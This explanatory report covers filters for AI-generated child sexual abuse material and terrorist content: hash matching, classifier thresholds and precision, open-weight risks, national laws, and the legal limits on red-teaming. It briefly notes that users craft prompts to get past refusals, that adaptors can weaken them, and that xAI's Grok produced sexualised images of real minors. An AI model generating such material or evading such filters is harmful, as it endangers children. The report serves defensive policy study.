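# Filters for specific kinds of harmful AI-generated content, and how they are tested before release

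## What a content filter does and how its errors are counted

A content filter is software that checks material on an online service and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Social networks have long run filters on what their users upload. Generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, also run them on users' requests and the model's responses.

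Developers forbid many kinds of content in their usage policies but build dedicated filters for only some of them. A dedicated filter is a tool that detects one category of content and is separate from the model's own trained refusals. The clearest example of such a category is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18, though legal definitions vary by country. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone made or altered with a generative model, whether or not it shows a real child. Terrorist content depicts, promotes, incites or gives instruction in terrorism or violent extremism, though it has no agreed definition. Regulators often call it TVE (terrorist and violent extremist material).

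OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers developers a free general moderation model that scores text and images for several kinds of harm. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to that model, and points approved organisations to a separate CSAM Image Classifier.

### The path of one request

An image service's first protection against producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the developer's choice of training data, made months before a user uploads a photograph to edit. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance from the US child-safety nonprofit Thorn, gives two reasons for cleaning that data. A model can reproduce abuse imagery from its training set. Some models can also combine things they learned separately, so a training set that contains both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children is a risk even if it contains no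 CSAM. Thorn therefore recommends that developers of open models keep the two apart. The video company Runway goes further. Its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes screening training data to keep out sexual content involving minors or adults.

Later in training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. These refusals are part of the model itself and depend on how it interprets the request, so users try to write prompts that get around them.

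The provider also runs checks as programs separate from the model. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, describes a safety monitor, which is a model trained to reason about content policy and the intent of a prompt. The monitor checks all text and images entering the image tool, and a violation in any of them stops generation. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company also compares uploaded files with a library of known CSAM and runs a classifier from Thorn to find abuse images that no one has catalogued yet.

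If the request passes, the model makes the image, and the monitor examines it before the user sees it. The output check matters because, as Thorn points out, a model can produce abusive material from an innocuous prompt. There is more to examine in a video. OpenAI's system card for the video generator Sora 2 lists prompts, output frames, audio transcripts, scene descriptions and users' comments among the inputs to its classifiers.

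The last protection applies to the user's account. At OpenAI, staff review conversations that a classifier has flagged, ban users who upload or request CSAM, and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that runs the national reporting hub. Many people use a model through another company's app, so the provider may see only the app. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* addresses this with stable user identifiers, which allow abuse to be traced to one end user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company added a milder response to attempts to find abusive material in ChatGPT. The user receives a warning and a 24-hour pause, and the conversation is removed.

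A prompt check and an output check often miss the same violating requests, because a case that is hard for one model tends to be hard for a similar one. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the same monitor does both jobs. If each check misses one violating request in ten and the misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both, but more get past when the checks tend to miss the same requests. Each extra check also adds false alarms by blocking some harmless requests that the others would have passed.

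### Hash matching

Filters compare uploads with known files by hash matching. An analyst first confirms that a file is illegal. A program called a hash function then turns the file into a short string of digits, known as a hash or fingerprint, and an organisation such as NCMEC adds the hash to a list. A service that holds the list hashes each new upload in the same way and looks for a match. The service never needs a copy of the original file, which it could not lawfully keep if the file were CSAM.

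*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains the difference between the two kinds of hash function. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but a copy that someone has resized or saved in another format no longer matches. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the image changes slightly.

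In Ofcom's simplified example of a perceptual hash, a picture is converted to greyscale, shrunk and divided into a five-by-five grid. Each square gets a 1 or a 0, depending on whether its average brightness is above or below the overall average. The hash of Ofcom's sample picture, read row by row, is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

The distance between two such hashes is the number of positions in which they differ. A compressed copy of the sample picture might differ in one position out of 25, and an unrelated picture in about half of them. The operator sets a limit, and two hashes match if the distance between them is at or below it. In Ofcom's notation, a file *s* matches a database *D* if *D* holds some hash *h′* for which *d*(*PH*(*s*), *h′*) ≤ *ε*, where *PH* is the hash function, *d* the distance and *ε* the limit. A higher limit finds more altered copies, but also more pictures that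 happen to have similar patterns of light and dark.

Systems in use measure more than brightness. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, converts an image to greyscale, resizes it to 400 by 400 pixels, applies a filter, divides the result into parts and measures them. It then compares images by the distance between their measurements, as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains. NCMEC uses PhotoDNA alongside two cryptographic functions, MD5 and SHA-1, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of companies' and NCMEC's transparency data.

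A filter that matches only exact copies of a video can miss altered versions of it. In the days after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Meta counted more than 800 versions of the attacker's video. The Australian regulator eSafety cited that number when it criticised Google for matching only exact copies of terrorist material on YouTube.

Both kinds of hash are limited because they compare whole files without regard to what the files depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. So a new photograph of a victim will pass even if other images of that victim are already on a list. Hash matching therefore works well on training data and uploads, where old files keep returning, but it catches almost nothing in a generator's output, because each newly generated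 image is a new file. An AI-generated image can be added to a list once an analyst has identified it, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* mentions an NCMEC list for such images, but this only helps catch later copies.

### Classifiers and thresholds

To detect new material, a service needs a classifier, a model that scores content for the probability that it belongs to a category. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are hard to obtain for CSAM because possessing them is a crime in most places. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes combining classifiers that developers can lawfully train on related traits, starting with sexual activity and age. OpenAI worked with NCMEC to train and test its own classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for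 Child Safety*. Few organisations can make such an arrangement, so the market is small. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM.

Services often buy the two techniques together. *CSAM Detection*, product documentation from the moderation company Hive, describes one tool that combines a hash matcher for known CSAM with a classifier for new CSAM, both made with Thorn. The matcher returns each match with its distance.

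A classifier outputs a numerical score, and a threshold usually turns that score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.8, an item that scores 0.83 is flagged and one that scores 0.79 is not. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's general moderation model returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. Developers can ignore the flags and apply their own thresholds to the scores, for example by blocking items that score 0.95 or higher and sending those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer.

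Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier reduces both kinds of error at once. A claim that a filter "catches 95%" of harmful items therefore means little without the number of harmless items it flags at the same threshold.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three measures describe these errors:

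- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the filter catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.

Recall is calculated only from harmful items, and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on how common harmful items are in the traffic, an effect that people tend to misjudge when they rely on intuition.

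A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which violate its policy. Its filter has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent.

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags one in a thousand of the nearly 10 million harmless requests, or about 10,000. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 95 divided by 10,095, or just under 1%.

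Written generally, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of requests that are violating:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to almost 9%. For half of all flags to be right, the filter could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

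The same arithmetic explains how a filter can look excellent in a test and poor in service. On a test set of 1,000 items, half of them violating, this filter catches 475 of the violating items and wrongly flags half an item on average, so its precision is 99.9%. Its precision is lower in service only because a smaller share of the items there are violating.

At its best, hash matching largely avoids this problem. eSafety cites error rates as low as 1 in 50 billion for some implementations, which at 10 million files a day would mean one false match in almost 14 years. Rates can be higher, because Ofcom calls the risk of errors in perceptual hashing "non-negligible", and the rate depends on how different the operator allows two hashes to be and still count as a match. Still, the gap between one in 50 billion and one in a thousand explains why a service might act on a hash match automatically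 but want a person to check a classifier's flag.

OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier to vetted organisations in November 2026. In published results, the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the old tool raised 100 flags and the new one 52, with the same true finds among them, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9. This comparison doesn't require a count of missed images, which live services can't produce because nobody labels the millions of images that pass unflagged. Absolute recall therefore remains an estimate.

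Early users of the classifier also reported results, and Newsroom America lists three that measure different things. Reviewers at fal, a generative media platform, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is the precision for those flags on fal's traffic, and it may differ on a service with other users. The moderation company SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is the recall for one type of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is closer to precision, but a company's decision to ban someone is a less exact measure than a reviewer's confirmation that an image is CSAM.

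An average can also hide poor performance on one group. Rodriguez and colleagues point to OpenAI's breakdown by race, where the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, the filter misses nearly four in ten images of abused Black children. OpenAI's is the first such classifier with published figures of this kind, so no one can tell whether competing classifiers do better.

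### Open and closed weights

All of this assumes that the provider runs the model, as it does with a closed-weight model. Users can reach it only through the provider's service, and every request goes through the provider's checks. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter the parameters, the numbers that training produced. A company may release both kinds, and Thorn's guidance lists OpenAI, Meta and Google under each.

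Once a user runs a copy of a model on their own computer, the provider can't check their prompts or cut off access by closing an account. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the user decides whether to run it. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion was published with a safety checker, a separate model for identifying sexual and other unsuitable images (CompVis, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*). Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, but the user can weaken them by training the model further. That may take no more than an adaptor, often called a LoRA, which is a small file of weight changes that specialises an existing model for a subject or style.

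The main remaining safeguard is the choice of training data. Thorn rates cleaning that data as having significant impact because it makes later misuse harder, including misuse that begins with retraining. A user who has abuse images can still put back what the developer left out, and Thorn reports that offenders fine-tune broadly shared models on existing abuse imagery to make new images of the same children. It therefore also asks sites that host models to assess them before hosting and to remove those built to produce CSAM. A high recall figure for a provider's output filter does not apply to copies of the model that run without the filter.

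Developers forbid many categories of content, so which ones get a dedicated filter? Why do developers and regulators handle CSAM and terrorist content differently when hash lists and classifiers can be used against both? How can anyone know before release that a filter works, when harmful requests are rare, users adapt, and the most direct test for CSAM would require producing the material?

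## The law on child abuse material and terrorist content, and who may test for them

Testing a filter requires examples of what it should catch. A company can usually collect real terrorist propaganda, because most democracies allow people to keep it for study. But it usually can't collect or make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because making or possessing it is a crime and a good purpose is rarely a defence. Providers' duties to report and remove content also differ between the two categories.

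### When possession is a crime

US federal law punishes anyone who knowingly produces, distributes, receives or possesses CSAM, with no general exception for research or journalism.

In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers making and distributing indecent photographs of children, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers possessing them. Both extend to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that AI-generated CSAM is already illegal to make, possess or distribute. A separate offence covers possession of drawings and other non-photographic images. The defences are narrow, and mainly protect people who have a legitimate reason to hold an image or who need to copy it to investigate a crime.

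The EU's Directive 2011/93/EU requires member states to criminalise producing, distributing and possessing child abuse material "without right", which lets them allow defences such as a medical or scientific purpose. States may also exempt someone who makes realistic images of fictional children solely for private use, if no abuse material showing real people was used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. Australia's Criminal Code covers depictions of anyone who appears to be under 18, whether or not the person exists. It excuses conduct of public benefit, but research qualifies only if a minister has approved it in writing.

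The law on terrorist content depends much more on what a person does with the material, and why, than the law on child abuse material does. No US federal law criminalizes merely possessing terrorist propaganda. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects even advocacy of violence unless the speaker aims to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. US terrorism offences cover acts such as supporting a designated foreign group, or teaching bomb-making with the intent that someone use the lesson in a violent crime.

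The UK goes further by making it a crime, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. This covers attack manuals but generally not propaganda with no practical use. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the Act has listed journalism and academic research as examples. The Terrorism Act 2006 also makes it a crime to spread a publication that encourages terrorism, if the person spreading it intends that effect or is reckless about it.

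EU law requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to terrorism, but does not require them to punish possession of terrorist content. Australia comes closest to treating terrorist content and child abuse material alike. Since January 2024, possessing violent extremist material obtained online has been punishable there by up to five years in prison, but the Criminal Code has defences for news reporting in the public interest and for academic or historical research.

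These exemptions are hard to apply automatically, because a file or prompt usually doesn't reveal the user's purpose. This matters little for CSAM, because hardly any purpose makes the material lawful. But a clip of a terrorist attack may be incitement on one user's account and news on another's, so a filter can identify the clip correctly and still be wrong to block it.

### What providers must report and remove

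| | CSAM | Terrorist content |
|---|---|---|
| US | Report apparent CSAM to NCMEC; no duty to search for it | No equivalent federal duty |
| UK | Remove it and report it to the National Crime Agency | Remove it; no equivalent reporting scheme |
| EU | Voluntary detection and reporting | Remove it within one hour of an official order; report imminent threats to life |
| Australia | Hosts refer it to the federal police | Hosts report and remove recordings of extreme violence made by the perpetrators |

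A US provider can't simply leave child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its servers after reporting it, because knowing possession is a crime, but it must keep the reported material as evidence. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this preservation period to one year, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025).

The UK's new reporting duty took effect through 2026 regulations that require certain platforms to register with the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Detection duties will follow under new Ofcom codes, which the government announced on 16 November 2026 in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). Pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find CSAM, and other platforms will have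 to use it against terrorist material.

Large platforms will also have to look for uncatalogued CSAM, but only in content users share publicly, according to Martin (2026) in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The codes would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

In the EU, a temporary framework allows providers to scan for CSAM voluntarily until 3 April 2028, while negotiations continue on a permanent regulation, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting such material. The one-hour rule for terrorist content comes from Regulation (EU) 2021/784, which exempts material shared for education, journalism, art or research.

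Lawmakers wrote many of these rules for services that host users' posts, and the rules fit AI generators poorly. The EU's one-hour rule concerns content that a host makes available to the public, so it probably doesn't cover text that a chatbot writes for one user in private. Australia's duty on violent recordings concerns real events, so it would not normally cover a wholly AI-generated scene. An Australian industry standard, in force since December 2024, partly fills the gap by giving some generative AI services duties on both child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material.

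### US law on images of no real child

Image generators can produce abuse images of children who don't exist, and US law on these images is unsettled. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not all. For example, it doesn't protect fake pornographic images of real teenage girls.

The uncertainty comes from a distinction in federal law between child pornography and obscene images of minors. The Supreme Court allows bans on child pornography, even when it is not obscene, because producing it harms real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without real children.

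Congress responded to the 2002 ruling in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers drawings and computer-made images. According to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an explainer from the US law firm Traverse Legal, the section is valid under that ruling because it covers only material that is also obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test for obscenity, a jury asks whether the work appeals to a prurient interest in sex, whether it is patently offensive by community standards, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

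In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors in the Western District of Wisconsin charged a man under that section with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of fictional minors. In February 2025 the federal district court allowed the production and distribution charges to go ahead but dismissed the charge of possessing the images. It based the dismissal on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit.

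The decision gives AI companies little protection because it concerns what a person keeps at home, while a company testing an image generator produces images on its own servers. The company also can't know in advance whether a jury would find a test image obscene, or whether the face in it will resemble a real child. State law adds to the risk. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a policy blueprint, cites a count of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025.

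Platforms face the same uncertainty when they find such an image. Pfefferkorn expects them to report everything, including protected speech, to a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year.

### The EU ban on AI systems that make CSAM

Most of the offences above concern people who make, keep or share the material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also restricts the AI system itself. It adds point (bb) to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, which lists banned AI practices. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate or manipulate material within the definitions of Directive 2011/93/EU. Those definitions concern visual material and live performances, so a chatbot's written story falls outside the ban.

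A new paragraph 1a then narrows it. A provider may not place a system on the EU market or put it into service in either of these cases:

- Generating or manipulating CSAM is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make CSAM a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

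An ordinary image generator that could produce CSAM is therefore legal if its safeguards are adequate. A single output that no one can reproduce doesn't make a system illegal. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it does so for the purpose of making CSAM. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

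The regulation doesn't require a dedicated filter. Its recitals, which explain the rules but aren't binding, list filtering as one possible safeguard alongside data cleaning, refusal training, prompt checks and abuse detection. Recital 12 treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of CSAM. A provider that runs its own service may have to follow up cases of misuse. For an open-source release, the recital takes the method of distribution into account.

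One objection is that the ban restricts free expression and the freedom to run a business. Recital 14 describes the restrictions as proportionate and closely tailored, because a provider of a general-purpose generator has to take only reasonable and adequate measures. Campaigners have pushed for the ban to go further. In *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation welcomes the inclusion of systems without effective safeguards, but the title shows that it wanted more.

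It is also unclear from Article 5 whether adding a small downloaded adaptor to an open-weight model counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, a base model that produces CSAM only with an adaptor falls outside the ban on inadequate safeguards. Otherwise, the base model's developer may have to guard against adaptors that other people make.

Article 5 contains no equivalent ban for terrorist content. A provider whose model writes extremist propaganda may break other laws, but not this one.

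### The UK image-generator offence and liability in Germany

The UK has taken a narrower approach that targets models specialised for abuse. The law already banned child abuse images but did not cover these models. The government's factsheet reports that offenders sell them, including some trained on pictures of a particular child.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image-generator. This is anything "made or adapted for use for creating" such images or for helping to create them. It can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence can cover a model adaptor as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years. Company directors and managers are also liable if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

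The Act protects people who didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what they had. It also protects anyone who received an image-generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom's online safety work. A hosting service is not liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removed the file once it found out.

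Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence takes effect on a day that ministers appoint by regulations. In late August 2026, the official legislation website still marked it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. It is unclear whether ministers have appointed a day since.

The UK government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", some of whom might fear prosecution because a general image model can also produce abuse images. It says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for CSAM. The wording largely supports this, since no one makes an ordinary image model for that use. However, the Act has no separate exemption for developers, so their protection depends on how courts interpret "for use". Pfefferkorn's earlier paper suggested a different test for US law, a narrow ban on models trained on actual photographs of abuse, which would depend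 on the training data rather than the model's purpose.

Ordinary criminal law may also apply to providers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that under German law, independent developers, researchers and company representatives may face criminal consequences when a user generates CSAM. Liability can depend on the type of image, the provider's moderation policies and the model's intended purpose. A person who helps with a crime is liable under German law only if they do so intentionally, but intent can include knowingly accepting that the crime may happen. A provider that has ignored repeated reports of abuse is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that has built and maintained a filter.

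### Who may generate a test image

A provider that must show its safeguards work would normally turn to red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce forbidden output. With CSAM, a successful attempt may itself be a crime. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, summarised in July 2026 what each group may do, mainly from a US perspective:

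| Group | View or hold CSAM | Use hash lists | Train a model on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions for developers are narrow. In some cases, a company may extract embeddings (numerical summaries of images) from CSAM it detects on its own platform and use them to train a detector. Direct access to the images requires a partnership with the police or a hotline.

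The table shows that legal permission to test and the ability to do it are poorly matched. Developers have the model and know how to test it, but can't lawfully generate the images. A hotline such as NCMEC is allowed to hold real abuse images, but not to prompt a model to find out whether it generates new ones. Police are allowed to do both, but Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the budget or the technical expertise.

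Developers therefore either test harmless stand-ins or avoid such testing entirely, according to the same paper. Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that legal risk was hindering CSAM red-teaming at mainstream AI companies. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-safety organisation Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more of this work if there were not "so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. Thorn also depends on outside partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. If one of its detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners' feedback before they can improve it.

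A spokesperson for the AI company Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain its methods. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a company has tested for the forbidden output itself or for something close to it.

The law restricts tests for terrorist content less than tests for child abuse material. In the US, a developer may generally ask its own model for propaganda and keep the results. In the UK, a test that produces a usable attack manual could come under section 58, but a genuine research purpose may count as a reasonable excuse.

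### The UK power to authorise testers

The UK has legislated to let chosen organisations generate illegal images in tests. The Home Office explains in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so they can't identify when a safeguard fails or check that a repair has worked. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), the UK hotline for reporting CSAM, raised the same difficulty. A tester who produced an illegal image, even by accident, would commit an offence.

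The original bill allowed the government to authorise tests only for investigating CSAM image-generators. In the letter *Crime and Policing Bill*, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) announced amendments that extended the power to cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Section 111 of the final Act lets ministers create a defence for authorised people who investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or test whether it can be used to do so.

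Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover. They include making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing prohibited images of children, and possessing written advice on abuse. The list also includes the new image-generator offence and offences on obscenity, extreme pornography and intimate images, but no terrorism offences. Ministers can change the list by regulations, but for now a terrorism researcher must rely on the defences in terrorism law.

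Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers must make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve, and then authorise each tester. It is unclear whether ministers had made any regulations by early December 2026. Until both steps are complete, section 111 does not protect a developer that generates CSAM in a test.

Ministers may authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test whether models can generate child abuse material, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, expects only a small number of testers. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes AISI's work with the Home Office on conditions to stop sensitive content from leaking, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

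One objection to authorised testing is that it creates more abuse images, which a careless or dishonest tester might let spread. The memorandum acknowledges the risk of a tester "failing substantially to comply" with safety conditions. To address this, the Act lets ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation and make breaches of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on individual testers, because the government considers choosing them an administrative task that may need quick changes.

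Rani Govender, representing the children's charity NSPCC, argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Under the Act, a developer that doesn't want to know what its model can do may choose not to apply for authorisation. A duty to test would remove that choice, but it would mean either authorising many more organisations to generate CSAM or having a few test everyone's models. That would be hard to combine with the small, closely supervised group that AISI expects.

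AISI also points out that pre-release tests on a base model can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models. A test can show that the released version resists abuse, but not how the model will behave after someone retrains it.

### The EU's "without right" defence

The EU's new ban, in point (bb), has its own exception for testing. The ban doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, and Recital 13 gives red-teaming and evaluation as examples of legitimate use if they are done to assess whether a system complies with the ban. INHOPE describes the exception as limited and refers to "authorised testing".

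A developer therefore depends on the criminal law of each country, and a test that is legal in one member state may be a crime in another. The exception lifts the AI Act's ban where a national defence exists, but it doesn't create that defence. According to the European Union's Recital 15, the ban also doesn't prevent prosecution under other laws. German law, for example, exempts possession that serves only official or professional duties, but a company would still need advice on whether generating new images qualifies.

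Providers must have safeguards that demonstrably work, but the most direct way to show this may be illegal where their engineers are based. A provider can argue that it needs only reasonable measures that match the state of the art, and that indirect tests are the state of the art while direct tests remain unlawful. Regulators have not had time to test that argument, because the ban has applied only since 2 December.

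EU criminal law is also changing. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to update Directive 2011/93/EU. According to INHOPE, the revised rules cover AI-generated CSAM and AI systems designed or adapted to produce it. The update still needs formal adoption, after which member states must write it into national law. They could define a testing defence in similar terms when they do so.

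### US safe-harbour proposals

The main proposal in the US is a safe harbour, a law that would protect developers from prosecution for responsible tests. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that companies are red-teaming "with one hand tied behind their backs", while people who misuse the models face no such restraint. She favours a short, narrow federal law. Some states, such as Arkansas, already exempt adversarial testing from their CSAM laws, but these exemptions do not protect developers from federal prosecution.

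The Department of Justice could act without Congress by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute such tests. It adopted a similar policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A president could also issue an executive order. However, a later administration could withdraw either measure, and neither would prevent a state from prosecuting. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn argues that these would not work at scale.

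In its April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes state safe harbours for good-faith detection, reporting and red-teaming. It also proposes clear federal protection for red-teaming with images in cooperation with the Department of Justice. OpenAI would benefit from these protections, but it proposes to exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct.

Critics fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to avoid prosecution for making CSAM. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would make the law harder to abuse, but it would also exclude independent academics, who might report failures that a company would prefer to keep private. The UK system could include academics, because ministers choose the testers.

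A law that seems to help large technology companies also faces political resistance. Mithani reports that Pfefferkorn described an attitude in Congress that "Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". Supporters can reply that a safe harbour for tests need not reduce a company's liability for what its released product does.

Legal protection might not persuade a company to test its models, though. After the Grok incident, in which xAI's chatbot made sexualised images of real people, including minors, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings and a safe harbour, Newser reports. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. A safe harbour removes a reason not to test, but it would do little for a company that doesn't want to test. Congress could pair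 it with a duty to test, similar to the one the NSPCC wants in the UK.

By late 2026 Congress does not appear to have had a bill dedicated to protecting these tests. Several related bills concern other problems:

- The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act would limit civil liability for companies that follow a voluntary framework for finding and removing CSAM in training data. congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) lists no progress since its introduction in July 2025.
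- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement. It passed the Senate in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).
- The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host the material. In June 2026 senators were adding it to the annual defence bill, as reported in MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026).

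Senator Cornyn, who introduced the PROACTIV bill, says it would encourage companies to screen their datasets. Under the bill, a developer could remove CSAM from a model's training data with less fear of a lawsuit, but would still risk prosecution for testing whether the finished model can produce it.

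## What companies have told regulators and the public about their filters

Most of what outsiders know about these filters comes from the companies that run them. Companies have less choice about what to disclose when a regulator with legal powers questions them than when they publish voluntarily. In March 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered six companies to explain how they had dealt with terrorist content from April 2023 to February 2024. It asked Google about YouTube, the file storage service Drive and the chatbot Gemini. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025) summarises the replies.

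The companies had to answer truthfully, but eSafety did not check their answers, and it withheld details that could help people evade detection. X challenged the order before a tribunal, so eSafety published nothing from X about its chatbot Grok. Meta answered a few questions about Meta AI, which it had not yet launched in Australia. Meta said it had assessed the risks of child sexual exploitation and terrorism and fixed problems that its testers found, but it did not name any filter. Google's answers are therefore the only detailed ones eSafety published about a generative model.

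### Google's filters on Gemini

eSafety asked Google about child sexual exploitation and abuse, a category that includes CSAM but also covers conduct such as grooming. Google described these protections:

| Stage | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Terrorist content |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hash matching, classifiers, and removal of links to known CSAM | Removal of links to known violating content, plus in-house tools for explicit or violent images |
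| Uploaded images | Hash matching | A classifier for policy violations, including terrorist content |
| Text prompts | Classifiers for child abuse, plus general prompt classifiers | General prompt classifiers |
| Outputs | General response classifiers, plus one for sexually explicit responses | General response classifiers |
| User reports | Child safety specialists review them and report confirmed material to NCMEC | The general trust and safety team reviews them |

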